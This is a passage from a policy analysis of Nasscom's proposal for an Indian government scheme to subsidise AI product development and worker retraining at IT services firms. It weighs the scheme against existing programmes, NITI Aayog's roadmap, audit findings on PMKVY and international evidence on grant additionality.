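To decide which work is eligible, the ministries could borrow NITI Aayog's definition of research and development in technology services. Under that definition, the work has to create new software, AI or engineering methods, involve "genuine technical uncertainty" and leave the firm with something it can reuse or protect as intellectual property. Development for a particular client, routine engineering, the automation of business processes and the deployment of existing AI tools don't count.

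The claims agent is hard to classify under this definition. The firm can sell it repeatedly, but it automates a business process and relies on an existing model. A strict official could reject it, along with many of the offerings Nasscom seems to have in mind. A looser definition could let firms claim support for ordinary work that clients already pay for.

A cap would affect large and small firms differently. If the scheme had ₹500 crore and no cap, five applications for ₹100 crore each would use up the budget. A cap of ₹2 crore per firm would spread the same money over at least 250 firms. Large exporters would probably find ₹2 crore too little to justify applying, which may be a good reason to choose a low cap.

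A firm that owns the product it builds has a strong incentive to market it, but it could also sell the product outright to a foreign buyer a year later. The government could require repayment in that case. Joint projects are more complicated because the partners need to agree in advance who may sell the result and whether other firms can use it. If the government made the results available to everyone, more firms would benefit, but the partners might keep their best ideas out of the project.

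The scheme's success would be hard to measure against Nasscom's estimate of the industry's AI revenue, the obvious baseline, because companies count that revenue in different ways and the total is rising without the scheme.

Each supported product's revenue from unrelated customers would be a better measure. The ministries could also compare the firms they support with applicants that narrowly missed selection. If the two groups had similar sales, the money probably made little difference.

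Three years is a short time for such a comparison. A firm might build its product in the first year, run trials in the second and sign its first large client in the third. Most of the revenue would come later, so the government would have to decide on an extension before it knew whether the products were selling.

### How the scheme differs from existing programmes

The government already spends heavily on AI and new technology. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, lists the AI Mission and the Research, Development and Innovation Fund among the government's initiatives, along with programmes for quantum technology and scientific research.

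The IndiaAI Mission is the programme closest to Nasscom's proposal. The Cabinet approved it in March 2024 for five years. Its budget is about ₹10,300 crore, according to Amit Kumar Tyagi, chief executive of TrueReach AI, quoted in SME Channels. The largest share of the budget pays for computing. By late 2025 the mission offered researchers and companies about 38,000 AI chips at a subsidised price of roughly ₹65 an hour.

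The mission also supports Indian AI models, and by late 2025 it had chosen 12 teams to build them. These include the start-up Sarvam AI, which released two large language models in February 2026, and Tech Mahindra, which means at least one large IT exporter already receives help. Smaller parts of the mission fund training, data, start-ups and applications for public services.

Lost billing can cost a services firm far more than computing. If the firm with 60 engineers rented eight chips and ran them day and night for six months, it would pay about ₹23 lakh at the subsidised price and lose well over ₹1 crore in billing. Tyagi's claim in February that subsidised computing and the tax holiday for data centres had "eliminated the cost barriers to high-end innovation" therefore goes too far for such a firm. Cheap chips matter a great deal to a company that trains its own model, but the claims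 agent's developer may not train one.

The Research, Development and Innovation (RDI) fund is for deep technology, meaning products that depend on new science or engineering, in fields such as AI, robotics and quantum computing. The government allocated ₹20,000 crore to it in Budget 2025-26 as the first part of a six-year programme worth ₹1 lakh crore (₹1 trillion), according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Indian Tech Leaders Look to Budget 2026 to Ease Scaling Hurdles*. A ₹1,000 crore scheme for IT services would be only 1% of that six-year total.

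The government launched the fund in November 2025. It works through fund managers, who mainly make cheap long-term loans to companies or buy shares in them. The projects it finances take years, so the fund's first year can't show much about whether the approach works.

This kind of finance suits a company with a risky invention better than a small IT firm that adapts an existing model to insurance claims. NITI Aayog's advice to the industry also seems to suit firms with money and experts to spare. NITI Aayog suggests that technology companies invest alongside the fund managers, provide technical expertise to projects or join research partnerships with universities.

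The government also supports start-ups by investing in start-up funds, a move Nasscom welcomed in 2025. But venture investors look for companies that could grow very fast, so a 15-year-old services firm with 60 engineers and steady profits is unlikely to interest them, even if it has a good idea for a product.

MeitY's list of approved AI suppliers gives companies access to customers, because government departments can use it to find firms for AI work. A firm earns nothing from being listed until a department places an order, which may well be for custom work that the firm can't resell. The list also does little for companies whose clients are abroad, as most of the industry's clients are.

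That leaves a fairly narrow gap. Small, established service firms get little help with the cost of turning client work into a product and selling it abroad. The IndiaAI Mission mostly makes computing cheaper, and the RDI fund favours more ambitious technology. Nasscom's scheme would add most if it helped pay for engineers' time, trials and the search for first customers. If it mainly bought chips, it would largely duplicate the IndiaAI Mission.

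The government could also fill part of the gap without a new scheme. For example, MeitY could use the mission to support commercial applications at service firms, and the RDI fund's managers could make smaller loans for software. That might be quicker than creating a new scheme, although both programmes would have to serve firms they weren't designed for.

### The NITI Aayog roadmap

Much of Nasscom's reasoning had already appeared in NITI Aayog's February 2026 roadmap for technology services. The roadmap sets a target of $750 billion to $850 billion in annual revenue by 2035, so that the sector can keep a 7% to 8% share of a much larger economy. That would require growth of about 10% to 11% a year from $265 billion in 2024. At growth of 5% to 7%, NITI Aayog projects revenue of only $500 billion to $580 billion, a shortfall of $250 billion to $300 billion.

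NITI Aayog derived the target from the government's GDP goals rather than from an estimate of what clients will buy. The shortfall is therefore the amount by which a forecast falls below that target, and should not be read as revenue that the industry is about to lose to AI.

The forecast already includes $100 billion to $120 billion from new lines of business. Of this, $40 billion to $50 billion comes from AI agents and $20 billion to $25 billion from software products, the offerings that Nasscom's scheme would support. If the scheme only helped firms reach those figures, the whole shortfall would remain. To close it with agents and software alone, the industry would have to earn about five times as much from them as NITI Aayog projects. The shortfall is therefore weak evidence of what the scheme could achieve.

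NITI Aayog's detailed recommendations to the government cover other matters:

- a single online system through which technology firms can get central, state and municipal approvals
- help for small and specialist firms to sell in markets such as Japan, the Middle East and Germany
- a national effort to prepare workers for AI

NITI Aayog's proposed help with foreign sales comes closest to the commercialisation part of Nasscom's scheme. It includes trade missions, a common brand for Indian technology services and an office that advises firms on foreign certificates, contracts and partners. NITI Aayog cites South Korea's trade agency, KOTRA, which includes small specialist firms in its meetings with industrial buyers in Germany. An introduction to three German insurers might be more useful to a developer of the claims agent than a grant, and would cost the government much less.

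None of the roadmap's detailed recommendations is a subsidy for developing products. Its executive summary does mention shared infrastructure, a national framework for digital research and development, and targeted research support for software and other fast-growing firms. Nasscom's proposal resembles these measures, but the chapter on recommendations doesn't develop them.

NITI Aayog expects companies to bear much of the cost. It advises them to link prices to outcomes instead of billing by effort, and to spend 1% to 2% of revenue on research and development. On the industry's $265 billion of revenue, that spending would be $2.7 billion to $5.3 billion a year. A government scheme of ₹1,000 crore over three years would add less than $40 million a year. That could help a few hundred small firms but would barely change the industry's total investment.

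Nasscom executive Sangeeta Gupta sat on the roadmap's expert council, as did Debjani Ghosh, who leads NITI Aayog's technology work and was Nasscom's president until 2024. The roadmap takes many of its figures from Nasscom's publications, including a 2025 report on AI and technology services. Nasscom may have developed its scheme from the roadmap, or the scheme and the roadmap may both draw on Nasscom's earlier work. Either way, NITI Aayog's support for the general idea shows some sympathy for it inside government, but adds little independent evidence that the scheme is needed.

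The roadmap's detailed advice most resembles Nasscom's scheme in its proposals for training. NITI Aayog wants a national platform for AI skills. It also wants the government to work with bodies such as Nasscom on a framework for identifying declining and growing jobs and helping workers move between them.

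## Retraining workers on real projects

Nasscom wants the scheme to link courses to "supervised project deployment", according to Business Standard. A worker would practise a new skill on a real project while someone more experienced checked the work. The training is meant for current employees who need to change roles and new entrants who need hands-on experience.

Nasscom's proposed retraining would combine a set course with real work under a supervisor. Classroom courses and online certificates usually end with a test on invented exercises, which shows an employer that the person knows the material but not how they would cope with a client's messy data. Apprenticeships involve real work, but they often last a year or more and prepare a beginner for a whole occupation. In ordinary training at work, people learn the job from colleagues without a syllabus or a test. Press reports on the proposal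 don't mention how long the supervised work would last or who would judge it. If the ministries left these details vague, firms could relabel ordinary work as training.

### The cost of retraining one tester

NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) describes junior software testers and first-line support agents as especially exposed, because AI can already do most of their routine tasks.

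1. The firm chooses a new role, ideally one for which it already has work. The tester might learn to check AI agents, for example by looking for unusual insurance claims that an agent handles badly.
2. The tester takes a full-time course for a month.
3. For the next three months the tester works on a client's project while a senior engineer reviews the results. The tester is still slow, so the firm bills only half the hours.
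4. An outside examiner assesses the work.
5. If the tester passes, the firm moves them to the new post.

The costs below use the earlier billing rate of $30 an hour and 150 working hours a month. The other figures are invented.

| Cost | Amount | Who normally bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Course fee | $500 | The firm, or the worker if they study on their own |
| 150 hours on the course, not billed | $4,500 | The firm |
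| 225 project hours, not billed | $6,750 | The firm |
| 60 hours of the supervisor's time, at $40 an hour | $2,400 | The firm |
| Assessment | $350 | The firm or the scheme |
| Total | $14,500 | |

The table leaves out wages because the firm pays the tester either way, but the firm loses the income from those hours. For a new graduate, wages are an extra cost, but the firm gives up no existing income.

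The course fee is only about 3% of the total cost, so a scheme that reimbursed fees would leave the firm paying nearly all of it. A firm that bills by time could pass part of the cost on to the client by charging for all the trainee's hours, perhaps without the client knowing.

If the firm can charge $36 an hour for the tester's new work and bills 1,530 hours a year, it earns an extra $9,180 a year and recovers the $14,500 it spent on training in about 19 months. If the tester leaves for a rival after a year, the firm loses money on the training, although the industry still has the skill.

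### Why small firms struggle to release staff

Small firms struggle mainly because they have few people between projects at any time. The industry calls these people "the bench".

Small firms find it harder than large ones to free workers for training. If one in ten employees is a tester and 15% of staff are between projects at any time, a firm of 200,000 people has 20,000 testers, about 3,000 of them free. It can send ten on a course without disrupting a client project. A firm of 200 has 20 testers and only about three are free, so to train ten at once it has to take seven off client projects.

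Each of those seven would spend 375 hours unbilled, which would cost the small firm about $79,000 in total. At the earlier figure of $22.50 an hour for pay and overheads, the firm makes a profit of roughly $1.1 million a year, so it would lose about 7% of that before paying for courses or supervisors. Half its testers would be in training at the same time, so it might miss deadlines. It may also have only one engineer who knows AI agents well enough to supervise trainees.

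The small firm could instead train two testers at a time. Five four-month rounds would take 20 months, which fits within a three-year scheme, and most of the trainees could come from the bench. So the rules should let small firms spread their training out. A requirement to train at least ten people at once would favour the large exporters, though officials might like it because it is easier to administer. Shared supervisors would also help, if clients let an outsider see their data.

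### Where the figure of 1.5 million jobs comes from

In its February 2026 roadmap, NITI Aayog claims that reskilling and redeploying workers can help protect about 1.5 million at-risk jobs. A footnote attributes the figure to a projection based on two Nasscom reports but does not include the calculation.

NITI Aayog produced its 2025 jobs report with Nasscom and the consultancy BCG. The report puts India's technology workforce at 7.5 million to 8 million in 2023 and projects 6 million by 2031 in a bad case and 10 million in a good one. The 1.5 million figure is evidently the fall from 7.5 million to 6 million. The loss would be 2 million if the workforce started at 8 million.

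These figures include technology staff in other industries, such as banking, which helps explain why they exceed Nasscom's count of 5.95 million for its own industry. In a separate projection for customer service, the number of jobs falls from between 2 million and 2.5 million to 1.8 million in the bad case, or rises to 3.1 million in the good one.

The projection for technology jobs assumes that IT services revenue grows by 3% to 9% a year and that the price per full-time worker rises by 5% to 8% a year as people use AI and average skills improve. The number of workers is revenue divided by the price per worker, so it grows only if revenue rises faster than the price. Six years of 3% revenue growth and 8% price growth would reduce the workforce from 7.75 million to about 5.8 million, while rates of 9% and 5% would increase it to about 9.7 million. Both results are close to the published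 ones, so NITI Aayog probably used a similar calculation.

The 1.5 million figure is the number of jobs that could be lost in a bad case, not the number that training would save, because neither assumption estimates the effect of reskilling. In this arithmetic, training can even reduce employment, because a more skilled worker brings in more revenue and the same total revenue then supports fewer people. Training protects jobs overall only if it helps firms win enough extra work.

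NITI Aayog's central forecast is also milder than the bad case. With the 5% to 7% revenue growth in its 2026 roadmap and a 5% to 8% rise in the price per worker, the workforce would stay roughly the same size or shrink slowly.

### Entry-level hiring in 2026

An IT firm can shrink its workforce without dismissing anyone by hiring fewer graduates as older staff leave. India's biggest IT firms are hiring far fewer graduates, according to CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* (2026). By April, TCS had made 25,000 offers to graduates for FY27, and further hiring depended on demand (Malik, *TCS made 25,000 fresher offers for FY27; future hiring depends on demand*, 2026).

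The five largest firms together added 16,055 employees in the first half of FY27, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). That is a small number compared with the roughly 930,000 people employed by TCS and Infosys alone. The rating agency Crisil expects net hiring in the sector to remain muted this year and next, according to Sangeetha G's *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (2026).

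Technology job openings fell to a 28-month low in June, but demand for AI, cloud and cybersecurity skills held up, according to Business Today's *IT hiring falls to 28 month low* (2026). In August, IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026) covered a report that found demand for technology work up 10% over a year even as entry-level IT roles eased. The two measures are hard to reconcile on total demand, but both suggest that experience and specialist skills matter more than before. HCLTech now offers graduates with specialised skills up to ₹18 lakh a year while it continues mass campus hiring, according to The New Indian Express's *HCLTech raises fresher pay for specialised skills as AI reshapes campus hiring* (2026).

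Some employers already try people out on real work before hiring them. At the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), India's best-known engineering colleges, companies are offering fewer conventional software jobs this season and recruiting more through internships, according to Business Standard's *Fewer software roles, new recruiters reshape IIT campus placements* (2026). This suggests that employers value supervised experience, though IIT students probably need a government scheme to get it less than other graduates do.

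Industry experts warned CNA that hiring fewer beginners could cause a shortage of experienced workers later. Junior engineers have traditionally learnt by doing the simple work that AI now does. A firm will still need senior engineers in 2032, but it can hope to hire them from a competitor that trained them. If every firm reasons this way, too few engineers get trained. This seems a better argument for supporting new entrants than the 1.5 million figure, since it doesn't depend on a forecast of total employment.

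### Trials in the United States and evidence from Singapore

The most reliable evidence on training for a particular industry comes from randomised trials in the United States. Researchers choose by lottery which applicants can join a programme, so a later difference in pay between those who can and those who can't is probably due to the programme. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviews trials of programmes for low-wage workers that combined screening of applicants, training in occupational and soft skills, and practical support. Earnings rose by 12% to 34% after training.

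Year Up, one of the best-known programmes, prepares people for work in IT and financial services and includes internships with employers, so it is fairly similar to Nasscom's idea for new entrants. Its results were consistent across locations and groups of trainees, according to Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews evaluations of social programmes. The website also reports large earnings gains in two trials of another programme, Per Scholas, but no significant effect from some programmes of this type.

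Katz and colleagues found that trainees earned more largely because they moved into better-paid industries and occupations. An Indian tester who already works in IT can't make that move again, so the American gains are a poor guide to what current staff would gain. They are more relevant to a graduate from a little-known college who would otherwise take a low-paid job outside the industry. But the programmes screened their applicants, so a scheme that took everyone might do worse. In an earlier version of the paper, Katz and colleagues suggested that employers provide too little training in transferable skills because they fear that rivals will poach the trainees. An Indian IT firm has the same problem when a tester it has trained leaves after a year.

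Singapore pays much of workers' wages during training, a cost that course subsidies don't cover. Under the Place-and-Train version of its Career Conversion Programme, a company hires a jobseeker and then trains them for a new role. The government covers up to 90% of the salary, according to e2i's *Career Conversion Programmes (CCPs) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), and another version of the programme is for existing employees. In 2024, the government raised the maximum salary support to S$45,000 per worker for an average six-month programme, according to Human Resources Online's *MOM Committee of Supply 2024* (2024).

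Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry compared Place-and-Train participants with control groups in its *Impact Evaluation of Workforce Singapore's Place-and-Train Career Conversion Programme*. The programme raised wages by 2.5% in the year of placement and by 5.8% to 6.5% in the next four years. It also raised the share who stayed in employment by 3.9 percentage points. The effect was stronger for people outside professional, managerial and technical jobs, which include software engineering.

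The programme looks much more effective without the control groups. Singapore's Ministry of Manpower reports that about nine in ten participants in the wider programme stayed employed for at least 24 months and about seven in ten earned more than in their last job. If the 3.9-point effect applies to them, about 86 of every 100 would have stayed employed anyway. Pay also tends to rise over time without any programme.

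AI Singapore, a national research and training programme, has an apprenticeship even closer to Nasscom's idea. Engineers learn by working on AI projects for companies. NITI Aayog reports that Singapore has funded more than 100 AI projects at $250,000 each and trained over 200 engineers, 95% of whom found jobs. However, engineers good enough to be chosen might have found jobs without the training. J-PAL North America (2022), a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, raised the same doubt about Pursuit, an American fellowship whose participants' average earnings rose from $18,000 a year to $85,000. The centre planned a trial to measure how much of the increase was due to the fellowship.

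### What went wrong in India's largest skills programme

India's experience with Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana (PMKVY), the government's main skills programme, is less encouraging. The results show how trainers and employers can behave when the government pays for certificates, but they don't predict how well IT training would work, because the courses were mostly for jobs such as tailoring, retail and electronics repair. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, examined the programme's first three phases, from 2015 to 2022, in *Skill Development under Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana* (2025).

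The government released ₹10,194 crore and the programme certified about 1.1 crore people. Almost half of them were certified for skills they already had, without substantial training. Of the 56 lakh people who earned a certificate through a course, 23 lakh (41%) found work. The placement rate was 17% in the first phase, 51% in the second and 13% in the third. The ministry blamed the pandemic for low placement, but it had also told the corporation running the programme that the main reason was choosing job roles without studying demand. That supports starting retraining with a role for which the firm has work.

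Linking payment to jobs didn't prevent abuse. In Kerala, trainers received the last 20% of their money only if graduates found work. The auditor checked 49 placements that two trainers claimed to have made at three companies, and the companies confirmed five. The state recovered ₹22.33 lakh and blacklisted the trainers.

Employers also abused the programme. One part let "best-in-class" employers certify the skills of their own staff. A film company certified 33,493 people as its employees, in roles such as actor, dancer and camera operator, although its LinkedIn page listed two to ten employees. An IT scheme based on supervised projects would be open to similar abuse if firms could assess their own trainees. The programme also kept poor basic records. The Wire reported that bank details for 94.53% of beneficiaries were zero, blank or unavailable.

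Industry bodies, including Nasscom, own 51% of the National Skill Development Corporation, which ran most of PMKVY. This connection is a reason to have trainees assessed by someone with no stake in how many pass, though it doesn't make Nasscom responsible for the programme's abuses.

FutureSkills Prime, an online platform run by MeitY and Nasscom, is closer in subject to the new proposal. It offers IT workers and students courses in AI and other newer technologies. No published study seems to compare its learners' later jobs and pay with those of similar workers, so there is little evidence on whether the courses help. Online programmes of this size also have trouble getting learners to finish. The Future Ready Talent programme, which industry runs with Microsoft, enrolled 1.86 million undergraduates in virtual internships, but NITI Aayog notes that completion rates remain low. Supervised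 projects might do better, because a supervisor and a client are waiting for the work, but they would reach far fewer people for the same money.

### Measuring jobs and pay

Counts of trained people are hard to interpret. IANS's *AI to Boost India's IT Sector, Says Nasscom* (2026) reports that Nasscom put the number of AI-skilled professionals in India at over 2 million in June. An earlier Nasscom estimate, which NITI Aayog cites, put supply in 2024 at about half of a demand for 800,000 to 850,000 people. It had supply growing by 15% a year, which would make only about 550,000 people by 2026. The larger figure probably uses a broader definition of "AI-skilled" that includes people who have taken a short course.

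At the industry's average revenue per worker, its AI revenue of $10 billion to $12 billion would support only about 190,000 to 230,000 people. Many of the 2 million may use AI in their ordinary work, which is useful but isn't a new role. Another 100,000 certificates would be very weak evidence of whether the scheme had worked.

The ministries should instead find out what job each trainee has a year later and how much it pays. The fourth phase of PMKVY already includes tracking for a year after certification, although the skills ministry has stopped linking the training to placement. Having a job is a weak test for existing staff, since most would have kept theirs without the training. They should be doing different work, which an assessor could check from project records rather than job titles, since a firm can change titles for free.

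A comparison group is just as important. If too many firms applied, the ministries could choose by lottery which ones started in the first year and which in the second. Comparing the two groups' workers on pay and roles at the end of the first year would give a fair estimate of the scheme's early effect. To discourage false claims, the government could hold back part of the money until it had confirmed a worker's new post with the employer and checked it against provident fund records. It would still have to pay most of the support during training, or small firms couldn't afford to take part.

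Good results for trainees could hide a loss for other workers. Suppose a firm has 100 testers, and AI leaves it with 30 testing jobs and 40 new jobs checking AI agents. Training all 100 wouldn't create the missing 30 jobs. Training some of them may only change which 70 people stay. The trainees would then appear to do better than their untrained colleagues because they had taken jobs those colleagues might otherwise have filled.

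Training would save more jobs if the firm were turning down work because it lacked skilled people. With an additional 30 capable agent testers, it might win another contract and keep all 100 workers. Steady demand for AI and cybersecurity skills suggests shortages in some roles, but the low number of openings overall makes an industry-wide shortage unlikely. The ministries could test whether training saves jobs by comparing total employment, including graduate hiring, at firms that started in the first year and firms still waiting.

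## Whether public money should pay for the change

Nasscom's case for a subsidy depends on four claims:

1. Building AI products and retraining staff cost money before they bring in any.
2. Small firms can't finance this by themselves.
3. India gains more from the work than the firm that does it.
4. Without help, India will lose jobs and market share.

Nasscom explicitly makes the claim about upfront costs. According to Business Standard, it says only that smaller providers have more difficulty with finance than large ones, not that they can't raise the money. Nasscom implies the claims about India's gains and losses when it argues, as IANS reports, that the country must become more competitive while AI changes demand, business models and employment.

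Even if all four claims are true, a grant achieves something only if it changes what a firm does. Economists use the term "additionality" for the part of a subsidised activity that would not have happened without the subsidy.

### A product that breaks even in year five

Suppose an AI product costs ₹10 crore to build in its first year and then earns ₹3 crore a year after running costs. The firm recovers its money about four months into year five. With a grant for 40% of the building cost, it recovers its money by the end of year three.

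| Firm's running total, ₹ crore | No grant | 40% grant |
|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | -10 | -6 |
| End of year 2 | -7 | -3 |
| End of year 3 | -4 | 0 |
| End of year 4 | -1 | 3 |
| End of year 5 | 2 | 6 |

Nasscom is right that firms have to spend money before they earn any, but this delay matters for policy only if it stops them from building good products. A hotel also costs money before its first guest arrives, and governments don't usually pay 40% of that cost.

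Whether the firm would have built this product anyway depends on how long it sells and what return the firm needs. If it sells for six years, the firm earns ₹18 crore on its ₹10 crore investment, a return of about 20% a year. A firm that needs 12% will build the product without help, and the grant will only add ₹4 crore to its profit.

A firm that needs a 25% return, perhaps because it doubts that any insurer will buy, won't build it. At that rate, the future earnings are worth about ₹8.85 crore when the firm has to spend ₹10 crore. A grant of ₹1.2 crore would change the decision, so a 40% grant, or ₹4 crore, is more than three times what is necessary.

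Officials can't easily tell the two firms apart, since both will say that they need the money. The cost of getting this wrong rises quickly. If the government gives ₹4 crore each to 100 firms, it spends ₹400 crore, and the cost of each additional product depends on how many of the firms would have gone ahead regardless:

| Firms that would have built anyway | Additional products | Public cost of each |
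|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | ₹5 crore |
| 50 | 50 | ₹8 crore |
| 60 | 40 | ₹10 crore |
| 80 | 20 | ₹20 crore |

If more than 60 of the 100 firms would have gone ahead without public money, the government spends more on each additional product than the product costs to build.

### Who can find ₹10 crore

The firm with 60 engineers from the earlier examples bills about $3.2 million a year. At a 25% margin and ₹90 to the dollar, its annual profit is about ₹7.3 crore, so a ₹10 crore product would cost it more than a year's profit. A 40% grant would cut the firm's share to ₹6 crore. That is still most of a year's profit, but an owner might risk it on one product.

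Borrowing the money is difficult. Banks prefer to lend against buildings and equipment, and half-finished software is poor security. Outside lenders and investors also know less than the firm about whether the product will work. A first client could pay for a custom version and let the firm resell it, but many clients insist on owning what they pay for. Nasscom's claim about small firms is therefore plausible, although its reported comments include no figures on refused loans or abandoned products.

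The claim doesn't hold for the large exporters. India's 16 largest IT services companies paid shareholders a record ₹1.3 lakh crore (₹1.3 trillion) in FY26, as Kant reports in *Indian IT firms paid record Rs 1.3 trillion to shareholders in FY26* (2026). The total, which includes dividends and share buybacks, was 36.3% more than the year before and came to 102.2% of the companies' net profit.

Buybacks of ₹18,000 crore at Infosys and ₹15,000 crore at Wipro were together nearly as large as the whole increase. That made FY26 unusual, but even without the buybacks the companies would have paid out about 76% of their profit.

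TCS paid ₹28,291 crore in dividends to its parent, Tata Sons, in FY26, down from a record ₹32,184 crore in FY25, according to Business Today's *Why Tata Sons got ₹28,291 cr from TCS in FY26* (2026). Tata Sons owns almost 72% of TCS, so TCS's total dividends were a little over ₹39,000 crore. In the first quarter of FY27, TCS made a profit of ₹13,349 crore and declared a further dividend of ₹12 a share, according to IANS's *TCS Q1 net profit slips nearly 3 pc sequentially* (2026). At that rate, TCS earns ₹10 crore, the cost of the product, in under two hours.

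Kant reports that analysts see the payouts partly as compensation for shareholders, since the 16 companies' market value fell 25.3% in FY26. The analysts also think the companies are reluctant to invest heavily in AI, and some worry about long-term growth as a result. The companies could answer that AI services need engineers more than capital, and that they have already funded every project worth funding. Either way, they aren't short of cash, and a grant would probably end up as profit.

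### What grants did for small and larger firms

The best studies of additionality use a regression discontinuity design, which compares firms that narrowly won a subsidy with firms that narrowly missed one. The two groups should be very similar apart from the money.

Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, applied it to research grants from the US Department of Energy's Small Business Innovation Research programme, which is open to American firms with fewer than 500 employees. Department officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, a number set by a separate office. On average, each competition had about ten applicants and fewer than two winners. The data cover 7,436 firms and $884 million of awards from 1983 to 2013, but the comparison starts in 1995, when records of the rankings begin.

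A first-stage grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10% to 19% and its chance of earning revenue from 52% to 63%. Winners also obtained about 2.7 times as many patents within three years. The effect on patents was very large for firms no more than two years old and close to zero for older ones. *Financing Innovation* (2017), Howell's published version, reaches the same broad conclusion, with stronger effects for firms that had more trouble raising money.

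The revenue result gives an idea of how often such a programme changes a firm's outcome. Of every 100 winners, about 52 would have earned revenue anyway, 37 earned none even with the grant, and 11 earned revenue because of it. A hundred grants cost $15 million, so the government spent about $1.4 million for each additional firm with revenue. That may still be good value if some of the 11 grow large, and the grants had other benefits, but most of them didn't change whether the firm earned revenue.

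Larger grants did worse. First-stage winners could apply for a second-stage award of $1 million, and Howell found no consistent effect of this money on venture capital. In 2012 the department spent $111.9 million on 111 second-stage awards and $38.3 million on 257 first-stage ones. The second-stage money could have paid for about 750 more first-stage grants.

*Are Incentives for R&D Effective?* (Bronzini and Iachini, 2014) studied a subsidy in northern Italy that went only to projects scoring above a threshold. It found no significant increase in investment for all firms taken together, but small firms raised their investment by roughly the amount of the subsidy, while larger firms didn't. If the ₹10 crore product followed the small-firm pattern, a ₹4 crore grant would add ₹4 crore of investment but attract no extra private money, because the firm would have spent the other ₹6 crore anyway.

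Another Italian programme paid for the applied development of innovations, which is closer to turning an AI prototype into a product. Public money unexpectedly ran short, so researchers could compare firms that applied before the shortage with firms that applied after it. *Evaluating the impact of innovation incentives* concludes that the programme didn't stimulate innovative investment. Good results for small firms in one programme therefore don't guarantee good results in another.

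British research tax relief works differently because any firm that meets the conditions can claim it. A reform raised the size limit for the more generous relief for small and medium-sized companies. *Do tax incentives for research increase firm innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2016) used tax records to compare companies on either side of the new limit on assets. It found statistically and economically significant effects on research spending and patenting. The firms near that limit were medium-sized, so subsidising work that firms would have done anyway may be a problem mainly with very large companies, and a size cap set too low could exclude firms that would respond.

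Firm size also matters differently when the aim is to create jobs. In a large Italian programme of investment subsidies that ran for more than ten years, each job created cost less at large firms than at small ones. Among firms of the same size, young firms were more cost-effective than old ones.

Nasscom's small providers are similar in size to the firms in these studies, but many are well established, and the grants Howell studied helped the youngest firms most. Those grants also raised the chance of getting venture capital more in immature fields such as solar and wind power (18 percentage points) than in mature ones such as coal and gas (7 points). The market for AI agents that handle insurance claims is immature, but investors were keener on AI in 2026 than they were on most energy start-ups, and the American grants did less when venture capital was plentiful. A 60-engineer services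 firm may see little of that money, so the average result could still understate how much a grant would help it.

None of the studies tested firms like TCS. In the American programme, even a "larger" firm had fewer than 500 employees. Even so, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary for the American economic research institute NBER, reports that awards to larger firms that win repeatedly seem to displace private investment. A company with half a million employees seems unlikely to respond more to public money.

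### Officials who can't pick winners

Howell's results suggest that MeitY's officials will choose firms badly, but that the scheme could work anyway. Three outside experts reviewed each American application before officials ranked it, yet the ranks didn't predict which firms would do well. The grants still worked, and Howell attributes this to firms using the money to build and test prototypes, which let investors see whether the technology worked.

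If officials can't predict which companies will succeed, spending the budget on a few large awards is risky. Many small grants spread the risk and leave more of the choice of winners to customers. Companies also have less reason to lobby for small grants. Howell found that the seniority of a region's members of Congress had only a very small effect on where the energy grants went, and suggests that making the awards small and dispersed helped limit that effect. The Indian scheme needs some similar protection against lobbying, since Nasscom wants the industry to help write the rules.

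Officials should also let firms choose the product. The US Air Force ran two kinds of competition side by side. In conventional competitions, it asked for something specific, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In open ones, firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. NBER reports that winning an open competition raised a firm's chances of selling to the military and of attracting venture capital, and led to more patents, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect. This is an argument against MeitY publishing a list of approved AI products.

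Competitions also take applicants' time. American firms told Howell that an application could occupy one or two employees for two months. At $30 an hour and 150 hours a month, that is roughly ₹8 lakh to ₹16 lakh of an Indian engineer's billing. With about six applicants for every award, as in the American programme, firms would together give up ₹47 lakh to ₹93 lakh of billing for each grant, or 12% to 23% of a ₹4 crore grant. A long form would also favour large exporters, which need the money least and have staff whose job is to write applications.

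### Limits, matching and payment by result

Nasscom could answer most of the objections about large firms by accepting a size limit. A generous limit would be ₹500 crore of revenue, where Nasscom's top membership band begins. The ministries would have to count the revenue of the whole corporate group, because otherwise Infosys could apply through a small subsidiary.

Another common safeguard is matching funds, where the government pays only if the firm also puts in money. This discourages careless projects but does little to ensure additionality, because a firm can count money it already planned to spend as its share. Howell notes that the subsidy Bronzini and Iachini studied required firms to share the cost, yet the larger firms still didn't invest more. A high matching rate can also exclude a small firm that has a good product but no savings.

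The government could instead pay by result. If it paid ₹4 crore only after the product had earned its first ₹3 crore from unrelated customers, taxpayers would lose nothing on failures, but the firm would have to find the full ₹10 crore first. If the government paid half of the ₹4 crore upfront, the 60-engineer firm would still need ₹8 crore, which is more than its annual profit.

A repayable grant deals with this better. Suppose the government gives the firm ₹4 crore while it builds the product and collects ₹0.8 crore a year for five years once the product sells. The firm then keeps ₹2.2 crore a year and breaks even in year four. If half the products fail and their firms repay nothing, the government gets back ₹2 crore of each ₹4 crore on average, before interest. Companies with plenty of cash would gain only the interest and might not bother to apply.

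If a programme requires enough paperwork, some firms with better options won't apply. In the American scheme, 37% of first-stage winners never applied for the second stage. Of these, 19% received venture capital within two years, compared with 8% of those that applied and won. The government saves money when such firms stay away, but the remaining applicants may include a larger share of firms with weak products.

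Nasscom has made more specific proposals before. For Budget 2025-26, it asked for grants to deep-technology start-ups of at least ₹2 crore to test a core technology and at least ₹3 crore to take a tested prototype to market, according to Outlook Business' *Budget 2025*. It also wanted a fund for these start-ups that could match private investment. The two grant stages would suit AI products too. At ₹90 to the dollar, the ₹2 crore grant is about $222,000, nearly 50% more than the $150,000 that worked in the United States. The American results support the ₹3 crore grant less strongly, and Nasscom asked for minimum amounts, although a maximum would protect the budget better.

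### What India would get back

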